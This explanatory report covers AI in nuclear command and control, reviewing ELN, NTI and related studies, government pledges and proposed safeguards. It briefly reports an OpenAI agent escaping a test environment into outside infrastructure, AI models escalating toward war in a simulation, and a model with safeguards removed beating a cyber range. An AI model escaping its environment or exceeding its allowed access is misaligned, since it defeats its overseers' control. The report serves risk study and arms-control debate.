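# Studies of AI in nuclear command by the European Leadership Network, NTI and the Future of Life Institute

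## Nuclear command systems and what governments have promised about AI

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the sensors, links, procedures and people a state uses to detect an attack, decide whether to use nuclear weapons and send out the orders. Computers have been part of it since the Cold War. In recent years arms-control specialists have asked what would change if nuclear-armed states built modern AI into these systems or the many others that feed them.

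Three non-governmental organisations have studied AI in nuclear command at length. The European Leadership Network (ELN) is a London-based group of former and serving European politicians, diplomats and officers. In 2023 it published a comparison of the P5, the five countries that the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognises as nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), which Ted Turner and the former senator Sam Nunn set up in Washington in 2001, works on nuclear and biological dangers. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), founded in 2014, campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, especially AI. Many people first heard of it through its 2023 open letter asking laboratories to pause training their largest models.

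The European Leadership Network (ELN), NTI and the Future of Life Institute all study systems they cannot observe, because states classify most information about nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). Each state's system also follows its own doctrine. Saltini (2025), in *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems*, a brief that the ELN republished, accepts that some speculation is unavoidable. The United States is the most open of the five nuclear-weapon states, yet Saltini found no official American document that spelled out a role for AI in the nuclear domain. Outside researchers mostly infer from doctrine, testimony, procurement news and interviews where AI would be most useful, and so most tempting to adopt.

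### From a heat signal to a launch order

Suppose a satellite's infrared sensor detects the heat of a rocket engine. Some minutes later, ground radars, which work on a different physical principle, check for an object on a matching course. Officers at a warning centre compare the satellite and radar data, consider other information, such as a current crisis or a space launch that another country announced last week, and judge how likely an attack is. If they take the signal seriously, they brief the head of state, who has a set of prepared options. If the leader orders a strike, staff encode the order and send it to crews in silos, submarines and bombers, who check that it is authentic before they act.

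A long-range missile takes roughly half an hour to fly between continents, so all of this may have to happen within minutes. In some scenarios, though, leaders would have days or weeks, notes Shanahan (2025), a retired US Air Force general who ran the Pentagon's first AI centre, in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*. He writes that American doctrine lists five functions: managing the forces, planning, monitoring the situation, deciding, and directing the forces once a decision is made. The Air Force alone owns more than 100 NC3 systems, and many sensors and networks outside NC3 also feed information into it. Other states define NC3 differently. In China the term refers mainly to software for command and control, according to Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, a study from the Stockholm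 International Peace Research Institute.

Governments want nuclear command systems to ensure that weapons always work when the proper authority orders their use and never go off or launch otherwise. The political scientist Peter Feaver called this the always/never dilemma in *Guarding the Guardians* (1992), because most measures that help with one goal hurt the other. A coded lock on a warhead stops a thief or a rogue crew, but it also stops a loyal crew if an attack has killed everyone who could send the code. Giving field commanders authority in advance has the opposite effect. Setting the alarm threshold of a warning system involves the same conflict, since a more sensitive detector misses fewer attacks but raises more false alarms.

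A second sensor can make an alarm much more reliable. In an invented example, an attack comes on one day in 100,000, and a satellite system catches 99 per cent of attacks but gives a false alarm on one peaceful day in 1,000. By Bayes' rule, an alarm then means a real attack only about 1 per cent of the time, because peaceful days far outnumber days with attacks. If a radar with the same error rates also gives an alarm, and its errors are independent of the satellite's, the probability of a real attack rises to about 91 per cent. The gain depends on that independence. If one piece of software merges both data streams before an analyst sees either, a single flaw can trigger both alarms.

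In 1983 the Soviet Union's partly automated Oko satellite system malfunctioned and reported incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real first strike to involve more than five missiles. Su and colleagues cite the incident as a warning about immature systems.

American early warning is still semi-automated, in that machines detect and track while people interpret. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi 2026) makes several concrete proposals for adding AI at this stage. Software could compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, or spot odd sensor readings that point to a broken instrument, which has caused nuclear false alarms before. Northrop Grumman was already developing machine-learning software in 2024 to cut false missile tracks for the US Space Force. In September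 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced plans for technology that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence data and find connections that analysts might miss. These ideas are attractive, and a good filter for false alarms would directly serve the "never" requirement. But the plan to combine data could also cause the sensors to lose their independence without anyone noticing.

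### Rules that people write and patterns that networks learn

Cold War automation used rule-based AI, which is software that follows if-then rules written by human programmers. Saltini recounts that militaries used it for the logistics of launch orders and for missile targeting and guidance. It works well in situations the rules cover and badly in others, but after a failure an engineer can read the rules and find the one that caused it.

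In deep learning, engineers train a many-layered network of artificial neurons on large amounts of data, adjusting as many as trillions of numerical parameters until the outputs are right. Nobody writes down the rule that the network ends up applying. Examples include large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and networks that identify objects in satellite images.

Such a network can be wrong without showing any sign of doubt. A language model can invent a fact, and a vision model can detect an object that isn't there. In a warning centre, the system could report a missile that does not exist or miss a real one. Opacity makes these errors harder to catch, because an officer with three minutes cannot trace how the network got from input to output. Saltini adds that making large models interpretable reduces their performance. This seems too strong, because researchers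 can study a finished network without changing it, although they work slowly and can explain only part of what it does.

Another problem is the shortage of data, which Su and colleagues describe as a common concern. History offers very few nuclear crises to train on. A launch classifier can learn from the infrared signatures of decades of test flights and space launches, but a model that advises leaders on an adversary's intentions has almost nothing to learn from, and its developers cannot check it against reality. An adversary who corrupts the training data may also skew the outputs in a way that no operator notices until a crisis, because nobody can read the network's reasoning.

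Saltini also lists misalignment, a mismatch between a system's behaviour and human values, among the weaknesses. The brief's example is a simulation in which five AI models tended to escalate towards war. Those models are now several generations old, so the simulation is weak evidence about current ones.

### Where the human sits

The usual answer is to keep a human in the loop, meaning that a person must make the final decision before a system acts. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, the system acts and nobody can intervene. The Soviet Perimeter system, a means of passing on launch orders after the leadership's death, came close to this. Governments that promise "human control" may mean any of several arrangements, and Su and colleagues found that states have yet to define which actions must stay under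 human oversight.

Requiring a person to make the decision doesn't settle how that person treats the machine's output. Automation bias is the tendency to accept the output even against other evidence or one's own judgement, and Shanahan expects it to be worst under the time pressure, ambiguity and stress of a crisis. The opposite problem is a trust gap, in which people disregard sound output. Saltini points out that either can spoil a decision even when the software works perfectly. Training against one can easily make the other worse. For example, an officer trained to distrust the screen, as Petrov rightly did in 1983, would wrongly dismiss a warning of a real attack.

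### The promises, from 2022 to 2026

In a working paper submitted to the NPT review conference in July 2022, France, the United Kingdom and the United States promised to keep human control over "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use. Shanahan observes that the three governments did not mention AI. They were restating a general policy, though a broad one, since "informing" covers what leaders know when they decide. The Biden administration used much the same wording in its Nuclear Posture Review that October, adding the words "human in the loop".

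In February 2023, the US State Department put the sentence into the first version of its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, as a best practice for every government. The final version, which the department published in November 2023, left out the sentence and every other reference to nuclear weapons.

Similar wording reappeared in September 2024 in the Blueprint for Action, a non-binding document from the Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summit in Seoul. About sixty countries endorsed it, but China, which sent a delegation, did not. On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and agreed on the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". China thereby accepted narrower wording, which omits "informing" and covers only the decision. Russia has made no comparable statement,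 although Saltini reports a consensus among Russian experts that human judgement will stay central.

In December 2024, Congress made it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a president's decision on nuclear weapons requires positive human action. This statement of policy, in section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, carries no penalty. A stricter bill from 2023, which would have barred federal money for any launch by an autonomous system without meaningful human control, did not pass.

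In the most far-reaching text, UN General Assembly resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), member states demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, whether or not the systems contain AI. They also urged nuclear-weapon states to publish doctrines that put this control into practice and rule out systems that initiate decisions on nuclear use autonomously. The Assembly's disarmament committee approved the draft on 6 November 2025 by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions, according to Klare (2025), *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The full Assembly adopted it on 1 December by 118 to 9, again with 44 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists the nine opponents as Argentina, Burundi, the Central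 African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States.

Six of the world's nine nuclear-armed states voted no. *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) reports that no nuclear-weapon state voted in favour and lists China among the abstainers. These votes do not show support for autonomous launch. France and Britain opposed the resolution even though its preamble cites their policy of human control. The American delegation said it objected to a companion resolution on military AI in general because it saw that text as a first step towards central global control of the technology. The same argument may lie behind its vote on the nuclear resolution. Like other General Assembly resolutions, this one does not bind states, but it put the subject on the agenda again for the session that opened in September 2026.

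### AI in the information that leaders receive

US Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear operations, has grown more open about using AI. General Anthony Cotton, then its commander, told senators in March 2025 that the command would use AI "to enable and accelerate decision-making" and that AI would stay subordinate to human authority. In September 2025 Shanahan wrote that there was no evidence of any nuclear state intending to put AI directly into NC3. Six months later Cotton's successor, Admiral Richard Correll, said AI and machine learning were "now integral to USSTRATCOM's mission" for interpreting vast data streams. Daryl Kimball's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Arms Control Association, 2026) quotes the remark. The command's mission includes operating the NC3 enterprise (Congressional Research Service, 2026), so Shanahan's statement now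 looks out of date. However, Correll did not say which functions use AI, and analysing data for the command is not the same as advising a president.

By August 2026 Correll was arguing that the United States must protect the integrity of the information behind operational decisions, according to GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander*.

Governments have promised least about the software that informs a leader's decision to launch. A leader can keep full control of that decision while relying, perhaps unknowingly, on an account of events that software has assembled. Shanahan worries less about a machine with launch authority, which states can prohibit fairly easily, than about AI in neighbouring systems. Examples include an image-recognition tool in a conventional targeting programme, or a language model that an analyst uses to draft an assessment that later feeds into nuclear planning. Small errors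 could grow as they pass from one system to the next. Kimball adds that the speed of AI may erode human oversight of both the plans and the decisions based on them.

A strike in a conventional war gives some idea of the problem. During the 2026 war against Iran, the US military used AI to analyse intelligence and identify targets, and on 28 February a strike hit a school in Minab, killing more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. Agahi sees the strike as showing what happens when people rely on AI-generated assessments without checking the underlying intelligence. That may be right, but the Pentagon had not released its findings by late November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026), and press accounts attribute the strike to outdated intelligence and ignored warnings as well as over-reliance on AI.

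The 2022 French, British and American formula in principle covers such information. But the three governments have not said publicly which actions count as "critical to informing" a decision, or what an analyst would have to do to maintain control over them. In November 2026, the Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* was still calling for agreements to turn a broad political principle into operational safeguards. At a minimum, Shanahan wants US national security leaders to require explicit disclosure whenever anyone uses generative AI in an assessment that supports nuclear options.

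## The European Leadership Network's study of the five nuclear-weapon states

In November 2023 the ELN published *AI and nuclear command, control and communications*, a comparison of the five nuclear-weapon states by Alice Saltini, then the network's research coordinator (Saltini, 2023). She wanted to learn where each country might use modern AI in its nuclear command system and what restraints the five could agree on. The US State Department's arms control bureau paid for the project.

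Researchers had written much more about American plans than about those of other countries. The ELN therefore commissioned non-governmental experts to write four bibliographies, on China, France, Russia and the United Kingdom, surveying official documents and domestic debates. Oleg Shakirov's *Russian Thinking on AI Integration*, which Saltini cites in the 2025 brief, appears to be the Russian one. For the United States, Saltini relied on a separate search of open documents. The four experts presented their work at a first workshop. Experts from all five countries, including scholars, defence practitioners and people from private companies, played two tabletop exercises and worked on recommendations at a second workshop.

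Saltini overstates the project's findings in writing that it "established how nuclear-weapon states are using and seeking to use AI". Bibliographies record what people have published about where AI might help, not what a military has installed. In the study's table of possible uses, every Russian entry comes from experts rather than officials.

### What the five countries want from AI

American sources were the most specific, describing AI that would improve early warning, transmit orders faster, give leaders more time to decide, and help find and track enemy weapons. Chinese analysts worry about this last use because AI that lets one state locate another's missiles threatens the other's ability to retaliate after an attack, and so raises the temptation to strike first. China has asked nuclear-weapon states not to use AI-enabled systems against each other's strategic forces. Chinese analysts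 still see value in AI for warning, surveillance and decision support, though they consider the technology too immature to support nuclear decisions.

Russian military analysts consider investment in military AI necessary despite the risks, because rivals are investing. Some want AI used throughout the command structure instead of only in isolated tasks. They regard radar data processing as a fairly safe use, which is surprising because a radar error could contribute directly to a false warning. Russian experts also mention semi-automatic transmission of launch orders, for which the Soviet Perimeter system is a precedent.

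French and British officials had said very little about AI in relation to nuclear weapons. Saltini suggests that French officials say little because they think the technology is too immature to discuss and because the French debate on deterrence is traditionally conservative. France worries mainly that other nuclear powers will rely too heavily on AI, and its plans include operating without AI in extreme situations. Britain had promised to keep its weapons under political control and worried about adversaries using AI unethically.

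All five states saw AI as useful for early warning, intelligence and surveillance, decision support and secure communications, but rejected full automation of nuclear decisions. Saltini had to infer China's and Russia's rejection from unofficial discussion, and their later statements have supported the inference. China joined the United States in the 2024 statement on human control. Russia wrote in its national report to the 2026 NPT review conference that human judgement plays "a decisive role" in the field of nuclear weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*.

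The five states may not mean the same thing by "human in the loop". Saltini lists this as a disagreement but also says it is unclear how far their interpretations overlap, so the finding is that nobody had defined the term. Su and colleagues found much the same two years later.

Saltini also expects nuclear doctrine to shape what each state adopts. A state that promises never to use nuclear weapons first, as China does, would want AI for early warning and fast retaliation, while a state that keeps the option of first use, as the other four do, would want it for early warning and fast decisions. These uses are so similar that a state's first-use policy is little help in predicting what it will adopt, and particular cases are more informative. Russia's doctrine at the time treated an attack on its NC3 as possible grounds for nuclear use, so Moscow cares about links that survive an attack. Britain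 depends on a submarine that is always on patrol and needs a secure line to it.

The countries also differ in how they get the technology. The Chinese Communist Party merges civilian and military innovation. In Russia, the state directs military development. Sanctions and emigration since the invasion of Ukraine have weakened Russia's commercial AI sector.

### The tabletop exercises

Participants in the two exercises had to manage a crisis in which they believed an adversary had built AI into its NC3 or was using AI-enhanced tools. The players were human, unlike in the war-game experiments where language models act as leaders.

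Many players fell back on traditional systems for early warning and data analysis. Saltini connects this with information overload, since leaders in a crisis may want simpler inputs. Players also tended to trust AI advice when it matched their existing beliefs. An aggressive recommendation would be easier to accept for someone inclined to escalate than for a reluctant player, who might dismiss it. Younger participants seemed more willing to trust AI output. Participants asked to understand the logic behind the output, because they could often judge a system's reliability only after the crisis had passed. They also wanted separate warning systems that did not use the same AI data sources.

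Saltini doesn't report how many people participated, how many chose each system, or how large the age difference was, so that difference could rest on a handful of people. It is also unclear whether distrust or excessive trust was more common, which a designer would need to know because the remedies conflict. The request for separate warning systems is the best supported of these observations because the case for independent sensors doesn't depend on the exercises.

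### A framework without scores

Saltini proposed a framework to help states decide which uses of AI are too dangerous by assessing both the model and the job it would do.

Five factors describe the model. Transparency is how far people can understand the way it reaches an output. Generalisability is how well it copes with different tasks, and performance is how well it does on benchmarks. Scalability is how much it improves with more data and computing power. Reliability covers invented outputs, vulnerability to cyber-attack, and misalignment.

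Each job that AI could do in nuclear command has a level of impact and a level of autonomy. Monitoring equipment health and choosing communication paths have low impact. Cyber defence, logistics and analysing sensor data have moderate impact. Suggesting courses of action in a crisis, detecting launch preparations and identifying targets have high impact, and autonomous retaliation has very high impact. Autonomy ranges from light automation of one task, through semi-autonomous systems in which a person makes the crucial decisions, to full autonomy.

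Here is how two possible systems might come out:

| Factor | Language model that suggests crisis options | Vision model that reads satellite images |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Low | Low |
| Generalisability | High | Low, if trained for one task |
| Performance | Strong on general benchmarks, unproven in nuclear crises | Testable against images with known contents |
| Scalability | High | Depends on the architecture |
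| Reliability | May invent facts or favour options its users would reject | May detect objects that are not there; an adversary may try to deceive it |
| Impact | High | Moderate or high |
| Autonomy | Semi-autonomous, if leaders decide | Light or semi-autonomous |

The vision model is a better test of the framework than the language model, which looks dangerous on nearly every line and which few people would need a framework to judge. The vision model's impact is moderate if officials describe its job as "sensor data analysis" but high if they describe it as "identifying prelaunch activities", and a model that looks for missile launchers leaving their bases does both. Saltini sensibly says that an opaque, error-prone vision model would carry high risk in satellite image analysis, but that conclusion comes from judgement, not from any rule in the framework.

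Saltini assigns no weights and leaves a scoring system to later work. An official therefore cannot use the framework to compare, for example, an opaque model that runs one sensor by itself with a transparent one that advises a president. NTI later ranked nuclear uses of AI.

Saltini treats better performance and greater scale as sources of new risks. This makes some sense for a general-purpose model, whose wider abilities give it more ways to go wrong, but a missile detector that performs better gives fewer false alarms. Anyone who turned the five factors into a score would therefore have to decide whether better performance raises or lowers risk, as well as how much weight to give each factor. The framework is still useful as a checklist, because officials who use it have to ask what a model will do as well as what kind of model it is.

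### A moratorium with two different endings

Saltini's main recommendation is that the P5 stop putting the riskiest models into the areas of NC3 where failure would matter most. This moratorium would chiefly affect large language models and other foundation models, large models that developers adapt to many tasks. None of the five governments has announced one.

It is unclear when the moratorium would end, because Saltini's report and the ELN's summary of it set different conditions. In the report, Saltini wants it to last until the models become "entirely interpretable" and the technological risks are solved. According to the summary, it should last until a comprehensive risk framework has been developed and agreed. Diplomats could agree on such a framework without any improvement in the models, so the moratorium could end under the summary's condition even if engineers never met Saltini's.

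Neither had happened by late 2026. Researchers still cannot fully explain how a large language model reaches its outputs, and nobody has set a test for "entirely". In July 2026 Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association quoted the judgement that such models "remain too brittle, skewed, and opaque" for intelligence analysis that informs nuclear decisions. On reliability, Nikita Gryazin, a policy fellow writing in the European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026), cites an OpenAI agent that escaped a test environment and got into outside infrastructure. Gryazin concedes that this does not show a language model could penetrate nuclear command, but argues that assurances about a model's behaviour are not enough.

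Even full interpretability would be an odd condition for lifting the ban. In *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration* (September 2026), Shanahan, the retired general, warned that frontier models bring "epistemic capture", a danger beyond automation bias. He is concerned with AI "shaping what commanders believe to be true", and a model that engineers understand perfectly could still do that. Saltini's 2025 brief allows that a vision model could be beneficial if other systems back it up and its makers have largely dealt with hallucinations and cyber risks, conditions that would not require full interpretability.

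The ELN's condition has fared no better. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* calls for a framework that would satisfy it. The NPT review conference was an obvious place for the five to endorse one, but it ended in 2026 without consensus on an outcome document, as the Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) reports.

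The most serious objection to the moratorium is that it would be hard to verify. Inspectors can count missile silos, but a model is a file that a military can copy onto ordinary computers inside a classified facility. A state that suspected its rivals of cheating would have a reason to cheat too, and Saltini herself says the fear of falling behind pushes the five states towards hasty adoption.

Saltini replies that a pause would itself prompt talks on methods of control and verification. Meanwhile, she wants the P5 to use their national reports to NPT meetings to describe how they manage AI risks, and to tell each other which AI developments they fear most. She also proposes a shared laboratory for red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. The first two proposals seem achievable, but the laboratory does not, at least for anything close to NC3, because each state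 would show its adversaries where its command system is weak.

Another possible reply is that a government has its own reasons to keep an unreliable model away from its nuclear weapons, whatever its rivals do, and that self-imposed limits need no inspectors. Herbert Lin includes such limits among the principles in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025). But these limits would not reassure anyone abroad, and they last only as long as the government believes the model is unreliable.

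### From a ban to a number

A year after the report, Saltini proposed a quite different approach. In *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, an article for the website War on the Rocks, Saltini and Pan (2024) wrote that excluding certain frontier systems may sound categorical but does not guarantee a lower risk of accidental nuclear use, an objection that also applies to Saltini's own moratorium. They proposed that states agree on a maximum probability of accidental launch, such as 1 in 10,000,000 per year, and then configure their systems, with or without AI, to stay below it.

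They took the idea from the regulation of civil nuclear power. By 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission had set a benchmark that a reactor accident should cause a large radioactive release less than once in a million years of operation. Under this approach, the regulator sets the outcome and the operator chooses how to achieve it. The commission illustrates this with a rule that a parachute must open above 5,000 feet, whether by ripcord or automatic device. Such a rule can still apply after the technology changes, which is attractive when AI changes every few months.

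Proving that a system meets the number is much harder. If a system fails with probability *p* in each independent trial, the chance of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below *p*, testers need enough trials to bring that chance down to 5 per cent. This takes about 3/*p* trials without a failure, because the natural logarithm of 20 is close to 3. A limit of 1 in 10,000,000 per year would therefore require about 30 million years of operation without a failure. The world has gone some eighty years without an accidental nuclear launch. Treated as the record of one system, this period rules out only a yearly risk above about 4 per cent.

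Saltini and Pan would avoid this by using an event tree, which breaks an accident into steps, and estimating the probability of each step. In an example with invented numbers, a warning system hallucinates a threat once in ten years. Backup systems miss the error one time in 1,000, officers who check the source data miss it one time in 100, and leaders act on it one time in 100. Multiplying these gives a yearly risk of 1 in 100 million, a tenth of the limit. Testing the backup systems to the 1-in-1,000 standard would take about 3,000 trials, which is feasible.

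The answer depends heavily on whether the steps can fail together. If the officers' screens run on the same software as the backups, the officers might miss half of the errors that get past the backups, which would raise the yearly risk to 1 in 2 million, five times the limit. No experiment can establish how often a president would act on a false warning. Saltini and Pan accept that these methods deal poorly with human and organisational factors, and that states may be unable to quantify the risk with confidence. They think the attempt would still be worthwhile because it would show how little a promise of human control guarantees by itself. That is a good reason to fund the research, but it is not yet a basis for an agreement.

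A numerical limit doesn't solve the verification problem either. Saltini and Pan prefer broad safety goals partly because compliance with rigid rules on AI is hard to verify, but they do not explain how Washington would check a Chinese estimate that depends on classified components. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* proposes regular reporting and audits alongside talks on automated barriers in command systems, but auditors would need access that no nuclear-armed state has offered.

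In the February 2025 brief, Saltini's threshold was that a failure of AI should never have catastrophic consequences. Unlike the numerical limit, this does not allow even a small probability of such a failure. Taken literally, it would rule out almost any AI whose output reaches a decision-maker, since someone might act on a mistake. A more workable reading is that something independent of the AI must always be able to catch the error.

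The brief advised the European Union to set up a task force on AI and nuclear weapons before the next REAIM summit, pay for research into high-risk uses, and submit a working paper on AI to the 2026 NPT review conference. The conference failed, ending the chance of agreeing on language about AI there. Another drawback of broad forums is that nuclear provisions may be dropped to win wider support. According to Saltini's confidential sources in the US government, Washington dropped the nuclear sentence from its 2023 Political Declaration to accommodate countries that support a ban on nuclear weapons. Those countries feared that rules on how to use nuclear weapons would make the weapons look legitimate.

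### Firebreaks

The ELN is now working on specific safeguards through the Firebreaks project, with the Arms Control Association and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab as partners and funding from the Carnegie Corporation of New York. The ELN's *Firebreaks* page describes the human-in-the-loop principle as necessary but insufficient to prevent every kind of accident. The partners plan to draw up a menu of targeted policies, test them in an American context with tabletop exercises and other feedback, and then ask experts on other nuclear-armed states whether the policies would work elsewhere. The ELN brings in experts from its European network for that second phase. This could correct a weakness of the 2023 study, which covered the views of all five countries but did not test any particular safeguard against the way each one runs its forces.

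The project builds on earlier ELN work that called for fail-safe reviews, in which a government checks its own protections against accidental, mistaken or unauthorised nuclear use. The European Leadership Network (2024) drafted questions for these reviews, including how thoroughly a state examines its NC3 for cyber-attacks on newly added technology. In February 2026, the ELN, NTI and three other organisations issued a joint statement supporting fail-safe measures. The statement, *Support for Preventing the Accidental, Mistaken, or Unauthorized Use* (European Leadership Network, 2026), lists AI in warning systems and decision-making among the dangers.

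In late November 2026, the European Leadership Network's *Nuclear Weapons and Emerging Technologies* page had podcasts and commentaries but no Firebreaks report. That month the Arms Control Association published the feature *Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration Into Nuclear Weapons Operations* alongside its call to make human control operational. The feature's title nearly matches the project's subtitle, so it may present some of the project's early work.

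Gryazin's commentary, which gives his own views rather than an institutional position, is the most concrete account of human control on the ELN's site. He writes that decision-makers must at least know when AI has generated an assessment, be able to challenge its assumptions and confidence levels, and have the authority and time to disregard it. He also wants layered firebreaks that stop AI tools from reaching data or functions outside their authorised role, and fail-safe reviews that states repeat as the technology changes. Time is the hardest condition to meet, so he recommends taking weapons off high alert, which would lengthen the period before a launch is possible and reduce the pressure to act on a warning.

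## NTI's ranking of nuclear uses of AI and its 2025 expert interviews

In August 2021, two years before the ELN's study, NTI published *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Hruby and Miller 2021). The paper ranked nuclear uses of AI, comparing five of them by benefit, risk and effect on strategic stability. Strategic stability is the condition in which no nuclear-armed state has a strong reason to strike first or race for new arms. Jill Hruby had directed Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, and had just become the Energy Department's under secretary for nuclear security. M. Nina Miller, a former NTI intern, was a doctoral student at MIT.

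NTI ranked the uses more than a year before ChatGPT appeared. It used "AI" to mean rule-based software or machine learning of the kind that recognises faces and sorts drone footage. It looked up to ten years ahead and, because states had disclosed so little, imagined most of the uses from what it knew of AI and nuclear systems.

The ranking takes the form of a chart, with benefit on one axis, risk on the other and a colour for the effect on stability. The axes have no numbers, and Hruby and Miller give no rule for trading a large benefit against a large risk. Their text supports roughly this reading:

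| Use of AI | Benefit | Risk | Effect on stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable communication | Highest in NC3 | Lowest in NC3 | Most stabilising |
| Decision support | Real | Low in the paper's summary, less certain in its comparison | Probably stabilising if done carefully |
| Early warning | Real | Errors are hard for people to catch in time | Good with today's sensors, mixed with new ones |
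| Automated retaliatory launch | Retaliation even after the leadership's death | Highest in NC3 | Most destabilising in NC3 |
| Fully autonomous weapons | Some, mainly in evading defences | High | Destabilising |

### Communication links and early warning

Reliable communication ranks best because it helps orders get through without influencing what the orders are. Software could detect intruders in the network, monitor its links and reroute messages when an attack destroys some of them. A government whose network recovers quickly has less reason to treat an attack on the network as the start of a nuclear war. But attackers could hack the defensive software or feed it false data, so Hruby and Miller wanted militaries to try it in less dangerous systems first.

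AI's usefulness for early warning depends on the sensors. With existing satellites and radars, AI could combine the data faster and add to the roughly 15 minutes a leader has to decide during a missile attack. Hypersonic missiles are harder because they manoeuvre and ground radars detect them late. Tracking them would require many more satellites, and probably AI to process the data. The longer the software tracks a missile, the better it can predict the target, but the less time remains to respond.

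Washington would see such tracking as extra warning time, but Moscow, which says it builds hypersonic weapons to get past American missile defences, would see it as a step towards shooting them down. Satellites that could find mobile launchers before launch would worry China and North Korea even more, since both rely on hiding those launchers. They might build more missiles or adopt a policy of launching on warning, so an early-warning system can make war more likely even when it works as intended.

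### Perimeter and the case for automatic retaliation

The Soviet Union deployed Perimeter in 1986 because its leaders feared that a first strike would kill them before they could order a response. The system activated if sensors detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and contact with the leadership was lost. Unless someone deactivated it within a set period, it automatically transferred launch authority to duty officers in an underground bunker, who could then launch rockets that beamed launch codes to missile silos. Russia reportedly keeps Perimeter as a backup to its main command system, Kazbek.

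Hruby and Miller acknowledge that such a system could be stabilising. An enemy has little to gain from killing the leadership if retaliation is certain anyway. A leader who trusts the system also has less reason to launch on a doubtful warning, because waiting no longer risks losing the ability to respond. The system can deter an attack on the leadership only if the enemy knows about it, but Moscow kept Perimeter secret during the Cold War.

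Hruby and Miller cite the risk researcher Anthony Barrett, who suggested that Perimeter might be triggered falsely, either by misidentifying a meteorite strike as American warheads or after a terrorist attack cut its communication lines. The system gives some protection by requiring both explosions and a loss of communications, but a large meteorite near Moscow could cause both. The officers in the bunker would then have to judge the situation with almost no information except what the system provided.

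Two American writers who taught military officers, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, proposed something similar, an AI system with predetermined responses, because attacks now leave so little time to decide. Hruby and Miller reply that it is hard to see why a nuclear war would go better at machine speed. They describe an alternative from James Winnefeld, a retired admiral. While missiles appeared to be in flight, the president would decide what should happen if nuclear explosions followed and he or she died. Forces would carry out the decision only after several confirmed explosions and a delay of some hours. This would address the fear of a decapitation strike without letting a machine make any decision, and a false alarm would not lead to a launch.

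The appeal of automation depends on how safe a state thinks its retaliatory forces are. A country with a few vulnerable missiles has more reason to automate than one with submarines at sea. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues more generally that AI's effect on stability depends fundamentally on second-strike capabilities, the forces that can still retaliate after an attack.

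### A ban on fully autonomous nuclear weapons

A ballistic missile steers itself to a target that people chose in advance. Hruby and Miller call a nuclear weapon fully autonomous only if it can also change course, avoid obstacles, select a target, or loiter and return without human involvement. They found no such weapon in 2021. Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, came closest, but they judged it probably semi-autonomous, with a detonation point set before launch.

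Autonomy could help a nuclear weapon get past defences, which might reassure a state that it could retaliate. But an adversary could not predict what a loitering nuclear weapon would do and might assume the worst. False GPS signals can already divert drones. Hruby and Miller therefore proposed a ban until engineers understand the technology and have proved it, with exceptions for some semi-autonomous functions. Jessica Cox and Heather Williams, two nuclear policy experts, had suggested a narrower rule for fully autonomous weapons that nobody could recall or redirect in a crisis.

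Hruby and Miller thought the broader ban would probably be easier to verify, but that is doubtful. A torpedo that follows a fixed route could look identical from the outside to one that chooses its own, and a software update could turn the first into the second.

### Recommendations to governments

Hruby and Miller's first recommendation was research on fail-safe systems, which do no harm when they break, and on ways to test AI before anyone relies on it. They wanted the United States to publish the results where security allowed, so that rivals would make their own systems safer. Herbert Lin's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* suggests this plan is limited because some of the risks are inherent in machine learning. Research may reduce those risks, but governments would still have to decide where not to use the technology.

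They also asked nuclear-armed states to declare their policies, and drafted three sample statements: that a human would always make the decision to authorise nuclear use, that states would not develop fully autonomous nuclear weapons, and that AI that suggests responses within NC3 would always include non-nuclear options. The 2024 statement by Biden and Xi comes close to the first. The third has received much less attention, although it is the only one that covers what a leader sees before deciding. It would be a modest safeguard, because software could list a non-nuclear option and still rank it last.

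The last recommendation was for military and expert talks on AI and strategic stability. Hruby and Miller suggested starting with cooperation on less sensitive matters, such as guarding nuclear materials, monitoring proliferation and setting technical standards for tests.

### Five years later

Hruby and Miller reported in 2021 that experts did not think attackers were yet using AI successfully to learn and improve their attacks. That is no longer true. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that in December 2026 an OpenAI model with its safeguards off defeated the UK AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network in every run. This strengthens the case for AI in cyber defence, which humans may soon be unable to manage alone. It also makes the "lowest risk" label harder to justify for any new software an intruder could reach.

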